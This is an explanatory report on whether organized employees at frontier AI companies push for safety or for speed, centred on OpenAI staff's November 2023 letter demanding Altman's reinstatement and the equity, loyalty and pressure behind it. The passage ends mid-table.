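# Whether organized staff at frontier AI companies would push for safety or for speed

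## What would it mean for lab staff to push for safety or for speed?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the National Law Review, California's 2025 statute SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the strictest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

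Employees of these companies sometimes act together to change what their employer or a government does. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board brought back the chief executive it had fired. In July 2026, employees of several labs asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if the need arose (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Some people who worry about AI hope such pressure could restrain companies that would otherwise be reckless. They are guessing that organized staff would lean towards caution more than their bosses do.

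### Why researchers have leverage, and how they use it

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, borrows a definition of bargaining power from labor economics: the ability to make failure to agree harmful to the other side while limiting the harm to oneself. AI researchers have a lot of it because so few people can do their job. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early-2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, repeats one technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the hiring wars of 2025 pushed pay packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that loses such people cannot replace them quickly, and Belfield adds that it cannot carry on with a skeleton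 crew.

Only a minority of staff have this leverage, though. Labs also employ recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, who can sign the same letter but whose departure would hurt the company much less. The leverage also may not last. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely expects companies to replace researchers with computer chips once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

An open letter is the easiest way to use this power. Staff sign a request to executives or a government, either by name or anonymously, with only the number of signers published. An internal campaign works through questions at company meetings, mailing lists and private talks with managers, and outsiders may never hear of it. A threat of mass resignation is harder to make. Economists who study workplaces call trying to change an employer "voice" and leaving it "exit", and the threat uses the possibility of exit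 to strengthen voice. Staff who carry out the threat lose that leverage, because they have nothing further to withhold. For this reason, one participant in the discussion under the forum post *What if AI safety employees unionised* likens resignation to a nuclear bomb.

A union is a standing organization that can bargain repeatedly. UK staff of Google DeepMind voted for one in May 2026, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. Some were considering "research strikes", in which staff do minor updates but withhold work likely to improve the main products significantly. Unions are rare in this kind of work in the United States. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (Andrias, 2026) puts union membership in professional and technical services at 1.3 percent. US law gives unions a right to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, and *What if AI safety employees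 unionised* takes this to exclude most questions of business strategy.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a new form of staff organizing, a conditional pledge. Each signer would stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues at every frontier lab promised the same. A website would publish the running totals and keep the names secret until the totals reached the threshold.

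### Who assumes that staff favor caution

The Brookings commentary makes the boldest version of the assumption. It calls the talent at AI labs society's "first line of defense and its last", arguing that employees hear more criticism than executives do, have less ego at stake in changing their minds, and have less incentive to maximize the stock price above all else. Andrias, who teaches labor law at Columbia, argues that these workers see risks before regulators or the public can, and that by acting together they protect society's interests as well as their own. The forum post *Unions for AI safety* imagines a union across several labs demanding a pause.

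Much of the evidence behind these arguments shows that staff have power. The Brookings list of actions by AI staff includes pushback against military contracts and letters about whistleblower protection alongside the threat to leave OpenAI, which got a fired CEO his job back. All of these episodes show that staff can win, but the OpenAI one isn't evidence that they win on behalf of caution.

A commenter on *Unions for AI safety* objected that AI workers don't obviously want more caution than shareholders and bosses do, and that the idea's value depends entirely on whether they do. The post's author reasonably replied that what matters is whether a company that has to bargain with its staff behaves more cautiously than one that doesn't. It might, even if the staff are no more careful than management, because bargaining takes time and gives more people a chance to object. Belfield's paper uses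 the term "veto player" for someone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. More veto players make change harder, but the status quo at a frontier lab is rapid development, so a staff veto might block a board's attempt to slow down just as it might block a new military contract.

Another view is that staff won't push at all. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, describes a common perception that AI workers are too skilled, mobile and free in their work to have much reason to resist their employers. Reis disputes this by pointing to past campaigns, but concedes that resistance seemed to have lessened. The paper predates the campaigns of 2026. Lovely, writing during them, thinks staff can influence whether a company signs with the Pentagon but doubts that they can stop it from pursuing its central project of automating human work.

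### Three tests of direction

"Staff pushed for safety" can mean that they asked for caution, that they wanted it, or that their action made development more cautious. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

What staff asked for is the easiest to establish, provided one reads the text they signed rather than news headlines about it. Headlines described the July 2026 letter as a request for "a way to pace AI" (Stan), a petition for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*), and a call for a slowdown (ABC7, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

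It is harder to tell what signers wanted, because people sign things they only half agree with. The best evidence concerns an earlier letter signed by a different group. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers, heard from 37 and spoke with 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Some wanted to prompt regulators to act, others wanted to give companies an excuse for caution, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, and these signers were not a lab's workforce. Still, the explicit request for a six-month pause was a poor guide to what its supporters expected, so a vaguer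 request from employees with careers at stake deserves at least as careful a reading.

The effect of a staff action is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. After employees protested in 2018, Google declined to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, as they had asked. As Lovely notes, Palantir then took over the work, so the protest had a large effect on Google but probably little on the Pentagon's use of AI. A well-timed staff campaign may also get credit for changes that executives would have made anyway. Curi's sources say that executives have been adapting to political backlash and safety incidents on their own.

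What staff ask for, why they ask for it, and what results can all differ. Suppose a lab with 1,000 employees plans to release a model in March, and 700 of them sign a letter asking for a three-month delay so that outside auditors can test it. The letter asks for caution, but only 200 signed because they feared the model was dangerous. Another 350 worried that a botched launch would spoil a sale of employee shares planned for the summer, and 150 signed because their manager had. The company agrees to the delay, but the result is more speed. It moves the launch engineers to the next, stronger model, which comes out two months ahead of schedule, and a rival uses the gap to release an untested system of its own.

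These should be scored separately rather than averaged. Someone deciding whether to help lab employees organize cares mostly about effects, but a forecast of what the same employees will do next year should give more weight to what they wanted, because the accidents that turned a delay into an acceleration may not recur.

### Different requests, different supporters

Staff can push for both safety and speed, and much of what they ask for has little to do with pace. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. If he had agreed, Google could have kept training models just as fast. An engineer who wants powerful AI as soon as possible, perhaps for medicine, could sign that letter, while a colleague who fears losing control of AI but doesn't object to military customers could decline to sign.

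Support for regulation is similarly ambiguous. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each model they release. A lab can do this without slowing down. Other rules could forbid a training run outright, so we can't tell whether a staff letter supporting regulation favors safety or speed without knowing which rule the signers have in mind. A demand for a change of leader is even more ambiguous, because its effect depends on who leaves, who arrives, and what each would have done.

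Even among people who do want to go slower, there is a split between a unilateral slowdown, in which one company slows while its rivals continue, and a coordinated one, in which all the leading companies slow together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model for this. Take two labs and give each a score for every outcome:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
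|---|---|---|
| **Own lab slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Own lab races** | 4 | 1 |

A lab scores higher by racing whatever its rival does: 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both labs race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. An employee who accepts these numbers will oppose slowing alone, which takes the lab from 1 to 0, and will favor an enforced agreement, which takes it from 1 to 3. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said publicly in July 2026, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." This statement doesn't show that he supports OpenAI stopping by itself.

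The numbers are open to dispute. Anyone who thinks the race is likely to end in catastrophe will score racing much lower, and may conclude that a company should stop even if nobody follows. The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues for this view. It responds to the objection that a closed company can do no more safety research by arguing that such research isn't reducing the danger much anyway.

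A person can also ask for the ability to slow down without asking anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says that until the summer of 2026 he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down, because the tools for doing so were bad and it was too early, but that he wanted the preparations made. Someone who signs a request for such tools may still think today's pace is fine.

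### Whether the leaders agreed

Each case should also record whether the company's leaders backed or opposed what the staff asked for. Employees can act as a check on their employer only if they are willing to go against its wishes, and a letter that the company's leaders also signed is weak evidence that they are. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers in July 2026, so employees took little risk by adding their names. By contrast, according to Lovely, Google fired 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

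Staff pressure can matter even when leaders already agree with it. One signer of the 2023 pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and an executive who already wants to slow down may need that cover when facing investors. Leaders are also sometimes split, as at OpenAI in November 2023, when employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

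### Shares, vesting and tender offers

Employees' equity stakes complicate all of this. An equity stake is an employee's shares, or rights that pay out like shares. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it is worth something only if the share's value rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once certain conditions are met. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a financial adviser's guide, tells Anthropic employees that they may hold options, restricted stock units, plain shares, or a combination.

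Employees come to own the grant gradually, usually over several years, through a process called vesting. If a researcher receives 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and quits after one, she keeps 1,000 and loses 3,000, worth $1.5 million at $500 a share. *What if AI safety employees unionised* treats this as a main reason to doubt threats of resignation, since few people will give up millions over a small breach of a safety promise. The favorable vesting schedules that Curi counts among top researchers' perks make quitting easier, because the sooner shares vest, the less money a researcher loses by leaving.

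Employees at an unlisted company can't easily sell their vested shares, because there is no public market for them. In a tender offer, the company arranges for investors to buy shares from employees at an agreed price. In February 2026, Anthropic was preparing a tender offer that would let some staff sell part of their holdings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Anything that worries investors before the sale can lower the price or stop the sale, so employees with shares to sell have a reason to care about what happens at the company in those weeks. After a stock-market listing, employees can sell on the public market, though a lock-up period often prevents them from doing so for some months.

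A company can issue shares that carry votes but no economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing to list on the stock market, creates such shares, called Class E stock, for employees other than the founders. Holders can vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the arrangement as letting founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of financially disinterested trustees that elects most of the board.

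## What did OpenAI's staff do in November 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. About 97 percent of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and by the following Wednesday Altman had his job back. Three of the four directors who had fired him gave up their seats.

### A non-profit in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company that could raise money from investors. Most of the staff moved there, but the non-profit's board kept control. OpenAI said at the time that it had designed the company to put the mission ahead of returns for investors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring,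 quotes the company's operating agreement, under which the mission and charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

Microsoft, the largest backer, had pledged as much as $13 billion by late 2023 in return for a capped share of future profits. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Microsoft got no seat on the non-profit's board. The largest investors in an ordinary company can usually replace directors who destroy the value of their shares, but nobody could do that at OpenAI.

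By the fall of 2023, three departures had shrunk the board to six people. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair), and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University center on technology and security. None of these outsiders held equity in OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2023). A majority of the board, or four members, could remove any director without warning, so the three outsiders needed the vote of someone who worked at the company.

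### The senior staff who wanted Altman out

Sutskever supplied that vote. Much of what the public knows about his reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival, accused the company of betraying its founding purpose. In sworn testimony from October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the run of departures.

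The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo. It opened with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he set his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

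OpenAI's lawyer exposed weaknesses in the memo when she questioned Sutskever. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, then a new model, had to go before the company's internal safety board for releases. In it, Sutskever had accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about this. He admitted that he had relied on Murati's account without ever asking Kwon, and that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He told the lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

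Murati stood by the general complaint when the case reached trial in the spring of 2026. In recorded testimony, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always" (Futurism, 2026). McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns". According to Piedmont Exedra, these were resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that OpenAI's senior leaders had raised.

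The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman had been honest. But testimony in the case showed that a few of the most senior employees had given the board the material to fire Altman before hundreds of employees pressed it to restore him. The senior employees worked in private and did little to find out what their colleagues thought. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

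### From the firing to the job offers

The board announced its decision on Friday afternoon. It said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job, but gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. The board expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two other researchers resigned the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

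Staff soon heard two accounts of Altman's firing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them in a memo that it resulted from "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with the company's safety, financial or security practices. McCauley testified that she and fellow directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account is secondhand, and she lost her board seat in the episode, so Lightcap's memo is better evidence of what employees believed. It gave them little reason to think that bringing Altman back would make anything less safe.

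The executives turned against the board almost immediately. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others told the directors at one meeting to explain the firing or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. The directors did neither. When Altman texted Murati, who had replaced him, to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the exchange became a joke online after lawyers showed it in court.

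Meanwhile the board looked for a way to run OpenAI without Altman. Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had proposed it. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

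Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate their return, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. At 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* (2023) quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the two men and some of their colleagues would join the company.

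### The letter of November 20

The Information reported the staff letter at 6:49 the same morning, about six and a half hours after the Microsoft news. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints it in full. The signers demanded that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman return. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

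The threat to resign was slightly softer than headlines suggested. Signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, but then promised to "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They added that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for everyone at OpenAI.

Most of the letter is about competence and process. The signers told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and complained that they had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. The outside directors did have 52 pages of written evidence, and both the man who wrote it and the woman who supplied most of it signed the letter. But the board had kept the memo to itself, so most signers couldn't have known about it and were judging the decision without seeing the case for it.

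The signers also objected that the directors had told senior executives that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". According to Sutskever's deposition, the executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". She had a point, because a non-profit that exists to make AGI benefit humanity might, in some circumstances, have to let its company fail. Sutskever granted that he could imagine such a case in extreme circumstances, though he thought November 2023 was definitely not one. To people who worked at the company, it must have sounded as if a director didn't care whether their employer survived.

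The signers did not ask OpenAI to go faster or slower. They mentioned safety once, near the start, when they expressed pride in the company's work on safety and governance. Judged by what staff asked for, the letter was about who should run OpenAI, and it could affect the pace of development only through the people it put in charge.

### How many signed

About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed the letter when it became public. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505, or 66 percent. Engadget had updated its count to more than 700 by 2:33 p.m. Eastern time that day. Some 200 people signed in roughly five hours, when news outlets were already reporting that hundreds of their colleagues had signed.

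Reports differ slightly on the final number of signatures. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which carried a Financial Times report, gives 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday, while other accounts give 745. Both figures round to 97 percent, and about two dozen people did not sign. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Many separate reports put the total above 700, so a few doubtful names would make little difference.

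Sutskever voted to fire Altman on Friday, but on Monday he signed a demand that all directors, including him, resign. He did not say that he would step down. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted that morning. The Irish Times reports that staff had increasingly pressured him over the weekend to change sides. He explained his decision in court in 2026, saying, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," according to CTech.

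Nobody had to carry out the threat to quit. The directors were initially prepared to test whether employees would really leave, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations who spoke to the Financial Times. They gave way before finding out. Although 97 percent of staff were willing to threaten to leave, the share who would have left could have been much lower.

### How much of the victory belonged to the staff?

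Executives, Microsoft and the investors all wanted Altman back or were content to see him return, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved by themselves.

The executives had started the campaign. According to the letter, the "leadership team" was the first to suggest that the board resign. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* concludes that this team was behind the plan to reinstate Altman. An ordinary engineer who signed was defying four directors but siding with almost every manager at the company, which is much easier than defying one's own boss.

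Microsoft had no vote, but it helped several hundred OpenAI employees threaten to resign without risking much of a gap in their careers. An employee who quit alone would have had to look for a job and leave a team behind. Microsoft offered to hire everyone together, under the same boss. Other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, invited OpenAI researchers to send in their résumés and promised to match their pay. Nadella also said that Microsoft would keep backing Altman whether he ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft, so the company stood to benefit either way.

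The other investors had fewer ways to apply pressure. Thrive Capital, a venture firm due to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares, led the effort to bring Altman back. Another early investor, Vinod Khosla, publicly called on Shear to quit. Some funds looked into suing the board, and a person at one of them told the Financial Times that legal action could come the next day. But a lawsuit would have been awkward, because the funds had invested in a company that promised to put its mission above their profits.

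The order of events suggests that the staff made a difference. Executives and investors pushed all weekend, but the board still hired Shear on Sunday night. It backed down on Tuesday night, about a day and a half after the staff's letter. Microsoft's offer also came between those two nights, so its effect can't be cleanly separated from the letter's. Probably neither would have worked without the other. OpenAI could have carried on under Shear with most of its workforce if only Altman, Brockman and a few researchers had moved to Microsoft. And if the staff had written the same letter with nowhere to go, the directors might well have doubted the threat and refused to back down.

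Sutskever's change of mind wasn't enough to reverse the decision. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman left, and the three outside directors still opposed Altman's return. Bringing him back took three votes, so at least two of them had to give in. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that the outgoing board had itself rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He was clarifying an old podcast remark, raised by lawyers, that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he had called a kind of governance failure.

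### The new board and the inquiry

The staff got most of what they had demanded. OpenAI announced the deal early on Wednesday, November 22, and Altman formally returned as CEO a week later.

| Demand in the letter | What happened |
|---|---|
| All four remaining directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the other seat |
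| Altman and Brockman return | Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, at first without board seats |

Murati went back to being chief technology officer. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, which the staff hadn't asked for (Crouse, 2023, *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*). The board lost its only AI scientist and its only AI policy specialist, and the new members had backgrounds in business and government. The Nightly's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* contrasts the academics and researchers on the old board with the business and technology experience of the new one. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI until May 2024, when he left to start his own company.

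As part of the settlement, Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which finished in March 2024. It found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also found that the directors had rushed, given key stakeholders no notice, and neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman respond. They had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and "did not anticipate" that it would destabilize OpenAI, as quoted in Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review*. Sutskever has also testified that the process "was rushed", because the board was inexperienced. The special committee expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman regained his board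 seat, and three more directors joined, all with experience of running large organizations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony, and Fidji Simo of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

It is debatable how much weight the inquiry deserves. Its committee reported to a board that existed only because Altman had won, and the staff had suggested that board's chair as a director. The public received only a summary of the findings. However, Sutskever, who had more reason than most to be suspicious, said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. WilmerHale also accepted that the board had been entitled to fire Altman, so its findings did not fully vindicate him.

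Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If WilmerHale is right, the board had not decided to slow down, so the employees weren't overturning such a decision.

McCauley's testimony complicates this but doesn't contradict it. She described growing doubts about whether the non-profit could meaningfully oversee the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A board in that position has to rely on what its chief executive tells it, so his honesty matters for safety even when no particular product is in dispute. The directors could have made that argument to the staff on Friday afternoon, but they instead published a sentence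 about candor. By Monday night, nearly all the staff had signed the letter.

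## Why did nearly everyone sign, and was it a vote for speed?

OpenAI's employees had many reasons to sign the letter of November 20, and most of those reasons had little to do with how fast the company should build AI. Some employees stood to lose a lot of money. Others trusted Altman, were furious with the board, or feared they would soon have no company to work for. Nobody surveyed the signers, so the evidence consists of a few personal accounts, some court testimony, and what is known about what the signers stood to gain or lose.

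### The Thrive share sale

When the board fired Altman, Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had made a tender offer for employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023), written on the day of the letter, reported that the offer was due to end in early December, that the investors hadn't yet wired the money, and that without Altman the deal was "as good as dead".

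Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the planned purchase was for up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more. Split evenly among 770 employees, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each. The real amounts must have varied widely, and some of the stock belonged to other investors. The sale was going ahead again soon after Altman was reinstated.

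The most direct account of the money motive comes from a former employee who signed. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general to defend the company's restructuring plan. A coalition of non-profits had brought up the employees' financial stakes in 2023, and the lawyers replied that there was "zero support" for calling the episode a cash grab motivated solely by those stakes. In Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the former employee called this "a blatant lie". "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the person wrote, and described many conversations about what the crisis would do to the tender, on the company's messaging system and elsewhere.

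The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The lawyers denied that money was the only motive, and the former employee's account shows that it was one motive and that colleagues discussed it openly. The former employee also said that many of them saw a choice between signing and "the company dying".

Money explains why employees wanted Altman back better than it explains why each of them signed. One signature among 700 hardly affects what a board does. An employee who cared only about the share sale could have kept quiet, left any risk to colleagues, and sold at the same price. Carrying out the threat would also have hurt that employee financially, since a mass departure to Microsoft would have ended any chance of the sale.

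OpenAI had tried to prepare its staff for this kind of conflict. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that employees had to sign an undertaking to put the company's charter ahead of their own equity, even if they lost part or all of its value. But the board never explained why the mission required them to lose money that weekend.

### Trust in Altman and anger at the board

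Some signers were plainly loyal to Altman. Voss (2023), an engineer who had joined OpenAI in 2019 to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), posted that Altman and Brockman had "earned my trust, over and over and over again". She wrote this on the Tuesday, before the outcome was decided, when public praise could still help them. Even so, her post shows that someone who joined OpenAI for safety work could also want Altman back.

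But public displays of support are a poor measure of trust. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* calls Saturday "the night of a hundred hearts", when most employees publicly backed Altman and Brockman. One of them was Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo that accused Altman of lying. The former employee who spoke to Obsolete said many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then".

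Anger at the board was probably more widespread than loyalty, and the best evidence comes from people who refused to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that he didn't sign "despite pressure to do so", but that by Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign because it had lost too much credibility with employees. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, didn't sign either, but said publicly that the board should go. Neither man was simply going along with his colleagues, so their low opinion of the board is stronger evidence than a few dozen more signatures would be.

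Aschenbrenner complained that the signers hadn't called for an independent board. They had asked for two independent directors, so he presumably wanted more.

The board's silence confused even people with far more power than OpenAI's engineers. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from directors about the specifics of their decision, and he called the situation "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Shear, the chief executive the board had just hired, planned to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to find out what had led to the firing, Abrams and Williams (2023) report in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*.

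Toner's testimony at the 2026 trial suggests why the directors found it hard to explain themselves. She said they had no single cause to point to, only "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). A pattern takes longer to explain than a single lie, so the directors had good reason to prepare a careful account before Friday.

### Fear of collapse, and belief in the mission

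Abrams and Williams quote an OpenAI researcher who said publicly that unless Altman and Brockman returned, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". Sutskever later gave much the same reason in court.

This fear was partly circular, because the main threat to OpenAI by Monday was that its employees would leave. But a single engineer who decided to stay would not have saved the company, and might have been left with almost no colleagues.

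A collapse would have wiped out the shares, the jobs and the research together, so it is hard to tell whether a signer feared for her money or for the mission, and many people must have feared for both. Those who cared most about safety also had reasons to keep OpenAI together. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned, in a remark Hetzner quotes, that its failure would "scatter teams everywhere" and lead to more competition, which people who worry about a race between AI labs generally don't want.

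Microsoft's offer strengthened this argument. A safety-minded employee could reasonably think that Altman was going to build advanced AI somewhere. He would answer to a non-profit board at OpenAI, even if it had new members, but to an ordinary corporation at Microsoft. If those were the only two possibilities, signing looked like the more cautious choice.

Most of the staff had a third option in principle, which was to stay and work for Shear. But several hundred people would have had to decide over a weekend to trust one another to stay, on behalf of directors who wouldn't explain themselves.

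### Pressure and fear of retaliation

In May 2024, Toner alleged that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. She had lost her board seat in the dispute and was describing other people's fears, so her account alone wouldn't be enough to establish this.

Two other accounts partly support her. A commenter on Obsolete's article knew "a bunch of people" who didn't fully support the letter but signed because they felt "overwhelming pressure". The commenter guessed that they were a minority, and added that anyone who signed out of fear of retaliation would be unlikely to admit it to people they didn't know well. This report is anonymous and secondhand, but it gives a good reason why few accounts of fear would have surfaced even if fear was common.

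Aschenbrenner's own history is the other. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He says that a company lawyer first asked him whether he and his team were loyal, and what he had done during the board crisis. By his account, the company also had several other complaints. It said it was firing him rather than warning him because it had already warned him about a security memo he had shared with board members. He had also kept his job for months after refusing to sign. Refusing may have counted against him, but it probably wasn't the main reason he was fired.

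In November 2023, employees' decisions about whether to sign depended on what they expected to happen. Someone with doubts about Altman had to consider that he might be back within days and know who had signed.

### How signing can spread

When people sign a letter partly because others have, it can collect many more signatures than their private opinions alone would produce. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

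In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts without any encouragement. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to act, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have joined.

Suppose one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2. The person with threshold 0 still acts, but everyone else now needs to see at least two people acting, so nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but participation has fallen from 100 people to one. An observer who saw only the results would think that the first group was strongly united and that the second contained one eccentric.

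We therefore can't infer from the 97 percent signing rate how many people would have signed unprompted. It could have been nearly everyone or only a few dozen. The count climbed during Monday, which might mean that people were following one another, but some of the later signers may just have been asleep when the letter became public, before seven in the morning in San Francisco.

Microsoft's offer lowered people's thresholds by making it cheaper to leave. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for what a hypothetical researcher with $2 million of OpenAI shares could expect from staying or leaving.

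| Colleagues who leave | She stays | She leaves with no offer | She leaves with Microsoft's offer |
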